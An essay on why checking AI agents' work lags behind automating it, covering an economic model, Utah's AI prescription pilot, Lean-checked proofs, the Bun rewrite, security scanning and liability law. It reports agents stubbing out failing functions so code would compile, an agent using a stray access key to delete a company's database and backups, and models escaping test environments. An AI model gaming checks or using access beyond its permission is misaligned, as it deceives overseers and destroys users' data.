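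Catalini and colleagues expect the gap between what AI can automate and what people can check to widen. More computing power makes more tasks cheap to automate, while people lose the experience they need for checking because junior staff no longer learn by doing routine work. In the simplest version of their model, experience settles at a level proportional to the total hours people spend on ordinary work and simulated practice. If work falls from 50 hours to 10 while practice stays at 10, experience falls by two thirds and, at the same wage, checking costs three times as much. Experts also speed up automation when they correct an agent, because their corrections become training data.

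Murray reports in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify* that employment fell by about 16% among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI. This early evidence is only suggestive, because employment figures don't measure skill at checking, and any loss of that skill would take years to show.

The most important claim in the model is that firms will find it rational to use agents for work that nobody checks. This follows from the checking rule. Suppose an error costs the firm $1,000 and its customers $9,000. At a 1% error rate, a $50 check prevents an average total loss of $80 but saves the firm only $8, so the firm skips it. Catalini and colleagues conclude that firms will check less when they bear less of the damage, and that competition will reduce checking further. Legal liability and insurance could counteract this by making firms pay for more of the harm.

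### Does human biology set the cost of checking?

Catalini and colleagues describe the cost to verify as "biologically bottlenecked" because it depends on human time and experience. Their prediction of a widening gap follows almost directly from this premise. If computing power lowers the cost of doing work but not of checking it, then as computing power grows, doing the work must eventually outpace checking it.

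Some work takes little effort to check, as the paper recognises. People can use an AI-generated mathematical proof without understanding how the AI found it, because checking a proof is much easier than discovering it. The paper calls this easy verification. If a check costs 50 cents instead of $50, it is worth running on a $10,000 claim even if only one claim in 16,000 is wrong. In such cases, cheap computing leads to more checking.

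One possible next step is to have AI check the work that only people can check now. Catalini and colleagues add this option to their model, so the cost to verify falls as computing power grows as well. They call it an illusion because the checker may share the blind spots of the agent it is checking. Five independent checkers that each catch 80% of errors would together miss only about 0.03% of them. But if all five can't detect the same tenth of errors, they will miss at least 10%, and adding more copies won't help. This objection is serious for identical checkers but weaker for a checker that relies on something the agent didn't produce, such as a bank record or a real-world test.

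Falling error rates also weaken the argument. In the model, whether a task counts as verifiable depends on the cost of checking it, with no regard to how often the agent gets it wrong. The harm from unchecked work does depend on this:

harm = misalignment × unchecked share × amount of agents' work

Misalignment here is the extent to which agents' work departs from what people intended. If it falls to a tenth of its current level while agents do ten times as much work, the total harm stays the same. If it falls further, the harm shrinks even without more checking. A footnote in the paper shows that a firm's best budget for checking falls as alignment improves, so leaving some work unchecked makes sense. The office with a 0.1% error rate should skip its $50 checks even if it bears the whole loss from errors, which is very different from skipping them because customers will bear that loss.

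Catalini and colleagues would reply that agents' behaviour drifts from people's intentions when people stop overseeing it. They assume this drift in their model but don't estimate how fast it happens.

The feedback delay is a better reason to expect checking to stay expensive, and it has little to do with biology. If a roof repair takes five years to fail, an AI checker has to wait as long as a person does to find out, though better sensors or simulations might reveal the fault sooner. The delay doesn't keep an expert busy for five years. In the model, it raises the cost because someone remains responsible for the outcome, and that can be a company or an insurer as well as a person.

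The effort of checking also depends on how the author presents the work. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) points out that an author structures an argument once, while every reader who verifies it has to reconstruct it. If 100 readers each need an hour, an author who spends five more hours to halve that time saves them 50 hours in total. Agents could do much of this extra work cheaply, for example by attaching the relevant clause and photograph to each figure in a claim.

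Catalini has since put the point less starkly, saying in an interview in Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives* that better monitoring tools, records of past failures and rules that put a price on risk would turn an "infinite, biological" problem into a "finite, economic, and technological one". That seems a better description, but human attention is a firmer limit when someone has to judge whether the result is what they wanted, because they may not know until they see it.

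### Utah's acne prescriptions

A medical pilot programme in Utah shows how an organisation can reduce checking in stages. In October 2026, the New York company Nolla Health announced that the state had authorised its AI to issue initial prescriptions for acne. *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026) reports that the one-year programme covers only treatments applied to the skin. An adult fills in a questionnaire and scans their face from five angles, and the system produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes.

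ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it. In the second stage, with up to 500 patients, the AI prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, physicians review a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or is escalated by the system. Routine reviews per 1,000 patients fall from 2,000 to 1,000 and then to 100.

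To move to the next stage, the company needs written approval from the state, at least 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events. Utah also asks companies applying for such pilots to plan for moving back a stage if results get worse, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*.

This is roughly what the checking rule recommends. Most errors in treating acne are easy to correct, so paying a physician to read every case makes less sense as evidence of reliability builds up. Nolla also has a reason to care about the remaining errors, because the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars it from using its terms of service to disclaim legal liability for harm the system causes.

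Suppose 500 patients pass through the pilot without a serious adverse event. By the rule of three, we could be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.6%, or about 1 in 167. This would be good evidence that the system does not seriously harm as many as one patient in a hundred, because a system that did would have less than a 1% chance of producing this result. But a system that seriously harmed one patient in a thousand would still have a 61% chance of producing it, so the result would provide little evidence about rarer harms.

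If the 500 include the first 100 patients, they provide less evidence about the AI on its own, because physicians could have stopped a dangerous prescription in any of those 100 cases. The other 400 would show only that the rate was below 0.75%. An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions, required physicians to review more patients. They review the first 250 in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. A clean record for those 1,000 would put the rate below 0.3%.

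These figures are upper limits, and the real risk is probably much lower. Nolla says acne treatment is low-risk and has decades of clinical evidence. But most of that evidence is about the medicines, while the pilot has to test whether the AI gives them to the right people.

A clean record is also only as reliable as the search for problems. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of such results to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm and how long they followed the patients. The second stage can end after eight weeks, and a patient who has a bad reaction might delete the app without reporting it. The average can also hide differences between groups. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule of three also applies to subgroups. If 50 of the 500 patients had a skin tone on which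 the face scan worked less well, a clean record for them would rule out only rates of harm above about 6%.

The other target, 95% agreement with physicians, can reveal common mistakes long before anyone gets hurt, but it would allow 25 disagreements in 500 cases, and the AI could be right in some of them. Agreement doesn't prove that a prescription was correct either. If the physicians see only the same scan and questionnaire as the AI, they will also miss anything the patient left out. Neither target measures whether patients got the treatment they wanted.

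In the third stage, the monthly sample should catch common mistakes quickly and rare ones slowly. Suppose the AI writes 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes the same mistake in ten of them. A 10% sample has about a 65% chance of including at least one of them. If the mistake occurs only once a month, the chance is 10%. Unless it caused a side effect, it would take ten months on average to turn up, and the first two stages leave only about nine months of the pilot's year for the third.

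## Evidence on checking in software, mathematics and research

Physicians who sample an AI's acne prescriptions could need most of a year to notice a rare mistake, while mathematicians needed one day to confirm that a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis was correct. The difference depends more on whether the checkers have something to compare the work with, and whether a machine can do the comparing, than on how hard the work was to produce.

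### A proof that took a day to check

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof that he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. The proof uses Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that such a formal proof goes down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

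In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Twelve referees worked on it for several years, then reported that they were 99% certain it was right but could not check everything. Hales then led a team that wrote a formal proof, finished in 2014.

Nobody could have refereed Alpöge's 17-million-line proof by reading it. At ten seconds a line, that would take about 47,000 hours, or 24 years of full-time work. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the fastest checking program took three and a quarter minutes to check the proof on 64 processor threads.

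The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of definitions and theorems, already contained an expert-vetted formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and got the same proof file. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved exactly matched the statement in Mathlib, and several checking programs accepted the proof.

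Programs that check proofs can have bugs too. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that people found a number of them in Lean's own checker and its rivals. Some people began to worry that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, has not seen an agent try this unless asked to. He still wrote a new checker, con-leche, the program that finished in three and a quarter minutes, and it comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

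### What the computer cannot confirm

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to confirm that the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on the mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, gives a two-line example that looks just like Fermat's Last Theorem. The real theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. The formal version uses natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, so it is false (0³ + 0³ = 0³), but Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement.

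That error would be noticed, since nobody could prove the false version. An error that made the theorem easier would be more dangerous, because the proof would still succeed.

The Riemann hypothesis was a favourable case for checking. Its formal statement is two lines long and relies on definitions already in Mathlib. The project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) produced the statement well over a year before Alpöge's proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

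Other theorems need far more reading. An AI system from the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with a famously long proof, and the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. At a minute a line, an expert would need about 93 hours to read them. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that the system managed to prove it.

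Readers may also overestimate how much the computer checked. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of those, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

People did more of the checking for another OpenAI proof, released on October 26. It establishes that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A computer had checked the proof, but a committee of five outside experts also assessed it and accepted it in November. Such a committee is useful partly because experts have to agree on which mathematical properties a theory needs before it counts as the one physicists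 use. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (2026), Douglas, Gross and colleagues also objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind the proof, a problem that proof checkers don't check for.

Formal checking is spreading to ordinary research. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains how any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can verify their own papers. A theorem's author is also the best person to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant, at least if they can read Lean.

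### When the old program is the check

Programmers rarely have a two-line definition of what their software should do. But when they rewrite a program in another language, they have the old version, and the new one should behave the same way.

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used Claude to rewrite Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and he had access to an unreleased model. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) explains that Bun's tests are written in a third language, so they worked equally well on both versions. On one Linux system, the tests make 1.39 million comparisons between what Bun does and what it should do.

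About 64 copies of Claude at a time translated 1,448 files into Rust code, which did not work at first. The Rust compiler, which turns the code into a program, reported some 16,000 errors. The copies worked through these errors and then through the failing tests. The number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23 in two days, and 11 days after the start, every test passed on all six types of computer. The AI would have cost about $165,000 at normal prices. Sumner thinks the job would have taken three engineers a year.

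The rewrite added about a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 2,000 hours, or a full working year, to read them. Sumner read a lot of the code but relied mainly on the tests and on AI reviewers. He also made sure the tests were really running, which was sensible because the agents sometimes took shortcuts. When he told them to get the code to compile, they replaced some of the functions that had errors with empty placeholders.

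The tests did not catch every fault that the rewrite introduced. Sumner lists 19 known ones, all of which his team has fixed. One came from a line of code that ran in development versions of Bun but that Rust left out of the finished product.

In another case, a test failed because the new version was better. The test expected Bun to fail on a file with 25,000 levels of nesting, but the Rust version could read it. An old program shows how the software behaved, which is not always how its users wanted it to behave.

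### Reviewing new code

In most programming there is no old version to compare the new code with, so companies have other programmers review each change before merging it into the main code. The most quoted figures on how AI affects code review come from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring engineering teams' work. In *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025), Faros reported that developers on teams with high AI use merged 98% more changes, while review time rose by 91%.

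Review time probably includes a good deal of waiting, which can grow much faster than the number of changes. If it measured only the time reviewers spent working on each change, they would be doing nearly four times as much work as before.

The software engineer Addy Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, cites Faros data from March 2026 on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. As teams went from low to high AI use, the median review took 442% longer, and merges without any review rose by 31%. Osmani thinks merging unread code became normal because reviewers couldn't keep up, not because anyone decided to stop reviewing.

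These numbers deserve some caution. As Osmani points out, Faros sells products in this market. So does CodeRabbit, which found 1.7 times as many problems in changes that AI had helped to write. Teams that start using a lot of AI may also take on larger projects or change in other ways.

Osmani also cites GitClear, which reports that daily AI users produce about four times as much code as non-users but are only about 12% more productive than they were a year earlier. He concludes that people have to review four times the code for about a tenth more value. That comparison is not quite fair because the two figures have different baselines, and some of the daily users probably wrote more code than their colleagues before they had AI.

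Automated tests can filter out some bad changes, but passing them does not make a change fit to merge. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked open-source maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed a benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The agents dated from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to comments, as a human programmer would, so today's agents would probably do better. But the tests checked only whether the code worked in certain cases, and maintainers also have to maintain the code after merging it.

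### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Computer security shows how making one step much easier can leave the later steps as the bottleneck. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 partners access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws in important software. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the limit on progress had moved from finding flaws to verifying, reporting and patching them.

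Each finding takes a lot of human work. Someone at Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, looks for an existing fix and writes a report. The project's maintainers then have to design a patch. By late May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical. About 91% were real flaws, but reviewers judged only 62% to be high or critical. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

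The table shows how the open-source work has gone since then. The May numbers for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). The November numbers come from *Glasswing* (KIberblick, 2026), an analysis on a German website.

| | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Findings by the model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
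| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers had patched about 6% of the reported flaws by May and 12% by November. Over the same period, the number of unpatched reported flaws tripled.

The queue is even longer before the reporting stage. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company found over 29,000 possible flaws in six months and reviewed only about 6,000 by hand. At that pace, reviewing the other 23,000 would take almost two more years, even if the model found nothing new.

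Outsiders disagree about how good the findings are. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives the most negative account, counting only 217 fixes. KIberblick explains that 217 is the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while maintainers have released patches for 629. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, so it has a commercial interest in the dispute.

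Its complaint about quality is better founded. Anthropic reports that 94.2% of findings are valid, but this figure covers only the 17% that outside firms have reviewed, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers see no reason to fix as valid. Anthropic itself calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

The difference between a valid finding and a useful one is clearest at curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. VulnCheck reports that curl's developers had published 34 of Anthropic's reports. They rejected 19 as not security flaws, confirmed six as minor and were still assessing nine. VulnCheck links these reports to a service for projects that want findings straight from the model. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* says the service skips human review. This is faster for Anthropic but leaves the checking to the project.

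Secrecy also makes Anthropic's claims harder to check. In June, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) complained that the company was asking people to trust it without seeing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unpatched flaws, because attackers could use them, but this leaves outsiders with little evidence to check.

Much of the delay comes from a shortage of people. In three weeks, companies using another Anthropic tool patched over 2,100 flaws, more than 20 times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by then. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source projects usually rely on volunteers. Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that the security team at the OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, stopped work for almost three weeks in September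 and October to rest.

A shortage of people stops being a limit if agents can do their work. Agents can already propose patches, and they can also filter their own findings better. KIberblick runs a small scanning service that double-checks each flaw and attaches a demonstration before reporting it, and says that projects have fixed the flaws in 80% of its 120 reports. But agents cannot make a maintainer's decision that a flaw matters and that a particular change belongs in the software.

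### AI as the checker

AI reviewers worked fairly well on Bun. Two copies of Claude reviewed each piece of work done by a third copy. The reviewers saw only the changed code, not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case they noticed that the program would release a block of memory while another component was still using it, a mistake the compiler had accepted. However, the reviewers and the tests both missed the 19 known faults.

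Copies of one model are likely to overlook the same things, and checking with a different model helps less than one might hope. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got an answer wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options on a four-option question would agree a third of the time. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them.

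Research proposals are harder to judge than code because they can't be compiled or run against tests. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. A model that guessed would do that well about 4% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence of skill. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored close to chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

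A majority vote of 13 models that were each right 60% of the time would match the people's 77%, but only if the models' errors were independent.

If people match the experts' labels only about three quarters of the time, the labels are probably not a very reliable standard. It would be better to carry out both proposals and compare the results, but that would take far more work than reading the proposals.

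### People as the checker

Human reviewers miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search cluttered images for a target, much as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

When reviewers catch a smaller share of errors, the error rate must be higher for a check to be worth its cost. If a check costs $50 and a missed error costs $10,000, a reviewer who catches 93% of errors is worth paying when more than 0.54% of claims are wrong. If she catches only 70%, the threshold rises to 0.71%. As agents improve, each check therefore prevents less damage, because there are fewer errors to find and the reviewer finds a smaller share of them.

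Reviewers also tend to go along with a machine's suggestion. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade breast scans with the help of what they thought was an AI system. The most experienced radiologists graded 82% of the scans correctly when the system's suggestion was right, but only 46% when it was wrong. Among the least experienced, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

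Both experiments used images, and people reading insurance claims may do better or worse. Airports deal with the problem by using software that sometimes inserts a picture of a weapon into a scan, which keeps staff alert and measures how many they catch. Offices could do something similar. For example, an insurer could have agents plant known mistakes among the real claims.

### The case that agents make checking cheap

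Osmani is more hopeful in his more recent *Agentic Verification* (2026). He still calls verification the main bottleneck in programming, but argues that agents make it much less work. Good tests used to take programmers a long time to write, and now they can ask an agent for them. He thinks people should spend less time reading every line and more time building checks that agents can run on their own work. An agent can then try a change, see it fail and fix it before anyone has to review it.

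He particularly recommends end-to-end tests, which run through the steps a user would take. For an online shop, these might be signing up, putting something in the basket, paying, and looking for the confirmation. He also likes property tests, which check a rule that must always hold, such as that an account balance never becomes negative. Software generates thousands of inputs to try to break the rule. This helps because agents, like people, tend to test the cases they already had in mind. When one system replaces another, he suggests giving both the same random inputs and comparing the results.

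Bun's experience supports him. Since the rewrite, software has so far run 100 billion tests with generated inputs on the parts of Bun that read files. These tests have led to about 15 proposed fixes for people to review, which is very little human work for so many checks.

Osmani acknowledges that an agent can misunderstand the task and then build the same misunderstanding into its tests. Suppose an insurance policy covers burst pipes but not slow leaks, and an agent interprets it as covering both. The agent writes software that pays for slow leaks, along with tests that count those payments as correct. Every test passes, and so would any more tests based on the same mistake. To catch it, someone who knows the policy has to specify the correct payment for at least one slow leak.

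Osmani advises turning each mistake an agent makes into a written rule or a test, so that the agent doesn't repeat it. Automatic checks could then catch some of the problems that lead maintainers to reject working code, such as duplicated functions or inconsistent names. The share of work that needs human judgement would shrink over time, though more slowly in a project whose goals keep changing.

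### Where checking keeps pace

The Riemann proof and the Bun rewrite were quick to check because people had already written down what counted as correct. Mathematicians had defined the hypothesis for Mathlib, and Bun's programmers had built up about 60,000 tests over five years. The definition and the tests took a lot of work, but agents could then use them as often as needed without taking up anyone's time.

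Checking is more likely to keep pace with AI in fields where more computing power makes more checking possible, as it does for formal proofs and test suites. Extra computing power helps much less when the curl developer has to decide whether a report describes a real threat, or when experts disagree about a research proposal. Catalini and colleagues predict a "measurability gap" between what agents can do and what people have the capacity to check, and it is more likely to appear in cases like these two, which depend on human judgment.

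Writing a standard is most worthwhile when it can be used in many later cases. An insurer that handles 100,000 small claims a year can justify the work of defining exactly what a correct payment is. A company choosing a new strategy, or a laboratory choosing its next project, may never face the same question again, and it will have spent the money before the results show whether the choice was right. Checking will probably keep lagging behind in this kind of work even when agents are much better.

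An easy check also does little good if nobody can act on the result. An agent can send a maintainer a proven flaw and a patch that passes every test, but the maintainer still has to accept the change and will be responsible if it breaks software that other people rely on.

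## Legal responsibility and insurance for AI errors

Some errors get through even when a company checks its AI agents' work carefully. An agent has no money and nobody can sue it, so the person harmed bears the loss unless the law shifts it to someone else. If no company will accept liability for agents' errors, people may have to keep doing work that agents could do well.

### Who pays for a deleted database

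On April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the main database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, explains that the agent, a Cursor product running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it had a problem with its login details. It found an access key for PocketOS's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the database. The deletion also erased the backups, according to the law firm Wilk Auslander's *Nine Seconds*.

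Suppose a car rental business lost $20,000 of bookings as a result. It could sue PocketOS, which deployed the agent, or try to recover damages from Cursor and Anthropic, which developed it. Its chances of winning depend on which legal rule it uses.

Contract is the simplest basis for liability. PocketOS sold a service that stopped working, and it makes little difference whether a person or an agent broke it. PocketOS's customer contracts may limit how much it has to pay, and its supplier contracts may limit how much it can recover. The commentator Goryachev, summarising a March 2026 report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, writes that a standard AI vendor contract caps damages at 12 months of fees. Under that cap, a firm that pays $100,000 a year for an agent and owes its customers $5 million could recover at most 2% of that from the vendor.

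A negligence claim does not require a contract, but the rental business would have to show that the defendant owed it a duty of care, was careless and caused the loss. The business might argue that PocketOS should not have left a powerful access key where an agent could find it. A negligence claim against Anthropic would be harder, partly because courts are often reluctant to make a company compensate strangers for purely financial losses.

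If an employee had deleted the database, PocketOS would probably have been liable for the employee's carelessness even if its managers had done nothing wrong. That rule applies to people who act for others, whom lawyers call "agents". Software is not an employee, so a court may instead ask whether the company was careless in how it used the software. A careful company might then avoid paying for an AI agent's mistake when it would have had to pay for the same mistake by a person. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk.

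Under product liability, a manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defective product even if the manufacturer was careful. This rule helps people who are injured or whose belongings are damaged much more than businesses that lose bookings. Professionals such as doctors and lawyers also have duties to patients, clients and courts that they cannot hand over to a machine.

### A chatbot's promise to a passenger

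The best-known ruling on an AI error concerns a chatbot on Air Canada's website. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of buying the ticket. But the airline did not accept applications after travel, as another page of its website explained.

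In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents and representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, called this "a remarkable submission" because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and that customers had no reason to check one page of the site against another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or 812.02 with interest and fees.

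The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada defended itself badly. It relied on contract terms it did not produce, and it gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. A company that produced favorable terms and evidence of careful testing might do better.

Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026) describes a similar ruling in June, when a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defence that users can check the information themselves. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) concludes that courts, regulators and insurers are making businesses pay for what their chatbots invent.

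When individual losses are small, a company may pay much less than the harm its AI causes. If Air Canada's chatbot had misled 10,000 passengers in the same way it misled Moffatt, they would have lost about 6.5 million dollars in total. But Moffatt had to wait 15 months for a ruling, and few people would go to that trouble for a few hundred dollars. If one passenger in a hundred did, the airline would pay about 65,000 dollars and have much less reason to fix the chatbot.

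### Lawyers who file invented cases

Lawyers vouch for the documents they file in court, even if AI wrote them. In an early case, *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York judge fined lawyers $5,000 in 2023 over a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The case appears in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by the French lawyer Damien Charlotin. The database contained about 712 decisions by the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By October 10, 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, according to the legal software company Vaquill, an increase of about five a day.

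Some penalties are large. ComplexDiscovery reports $109,700 in sanctions and costs against one lawyer in Oregon, and a $30,000 fine from a federal appeals court. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York judge ended a lawyer's case and then ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered his use of AI.

Other penalties are small. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* describes a lawyer whose clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them, then filed the result without reading it. The judge fined him $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course.

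A lawyer who saves $800 by not checking a brief comes out ahead financially, on average, if the chance of a $5,000 fine is below 16%. Damage to the lawyer's reputation is probably the stronger deterrent. But the number of cases has kept rising, so liability has not stopped lawyers from using AI or made all of them check its work. The database cannot show whether lawyers are getting more careless, because they are also using AI more.

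Responsibility can fall on someone who had little chance to check the work. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that a Delaware judge found three lawyers had broken professional rules. One had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge imposed $3,000 sanctions on the other two.

### When an agent acts for its user

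*Amazon v. Perplexity* concerns an AI agent's actions, whereas the rulings against Air Canada, Google and the lawyers concerned false statements. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can log in to a user's Amazon account and shop there. Amazon sued under a federal anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and a similar California law, alleging that the assistant broke Amazon's terms of service and did not identify itself as an AI agent.

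In March 2026, a district court ordered Perplexity to stop its AI agent from accessing Amazon's website. The judge held that Perplexity needed Amazon's consent as well as the user's, according to the JOLT Digest, from a Harvard law journal. On August 4, the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals lifted the order, holding that the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Amazon asked the court to reconsider, but in September the court left the ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

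The reasoning depended on how the agent worked. The agent takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which sends back instructions. Perplexity's servers never communicate directly with Amazon's. Cooley notes that the result might differ for an agent that is more autonomous or connects directly to the website.

That could matter a great deal when many agents run in parallel. A customer's laptop can run only a few agents, so a company that wants a thousand will usually run them in a data centre. If the agents' developer owns the data centre's computers and they connect directly to Amazon, the developer can't rely on the same argument.

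The ruling also doesn't settle who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing. It was a preliminary decision about two anti-hacking laws, and the judges left open claims based on contract or negligence. If the assistant ordered 100 freezers instead of one, the user might still have to argue with Amazon about returning the extras and with Perplexity about the cost.

### Blaming the machine

Sometimes the developer is the only party that could be responsible. *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (Stan, 2026) discusses incidents in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and hacked other companies. No customer had asked them to, and Stan finds no clear legal answer to who should pay. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls the general question "wide open".

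Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". The law, passed as AB 316, took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. An analysis for the California Legislature explains that negligence law looks for a human action behind the harm and can excuse a defendant when the harm had an independent cause, so a company might otherwise present its own AI as that cause.

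Under AB 316, a defendant can still contest liability for an AI error by arguing that the AI did not cause the loss, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. The foreseeability argument may weaken with each published incident. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* warns companies that jurors may treat unexpected AI conduct as foreseeable and as evidence of poor safeguards.

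### What changes in Europe

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, explicitly treats software as a product. It applies to products put on the market after December 8, 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from December 9.

Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer withholds relevant evidence, or if technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that one is likely. The manufacturer can rebut these presumptions. It can also avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, an argument that AI developers may well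 try. But the manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes the injured person.

The directive is much less useful for errors in office work. Only people, not companies, can claim under it, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of data. It excludes property used solely for professional purposes and any data used for professional purposes. If an AI agent deleted a family's photographs, the family could claim for any resulting financial loss, but PocketOS could not claim for its database. The directive also doesn't seem to help a homeowner whose insurer's AI agent wrongly rejects a $6,200 roof claim, because the agent hasn't damaged the roof. She would have to rely on her contract with the insurer.

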